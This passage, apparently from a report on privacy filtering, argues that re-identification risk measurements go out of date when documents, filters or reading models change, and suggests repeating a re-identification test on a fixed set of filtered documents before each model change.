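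These measurements all go out of date when the text, the filter or the reader changes. A new note template or a move to another department changes the text, and new instructions can change the filter, as PAPILLON's rise from 7.5% to 35.8% shows. A new reader changes what can be recovered even if the filter removes the same words, as happened when newer models were used on Wen and Li's filtered interviews. An organisation can keep a fixed set of filtered test documents, invented or already public, and repeat a re-identification attack on them before each change of model.
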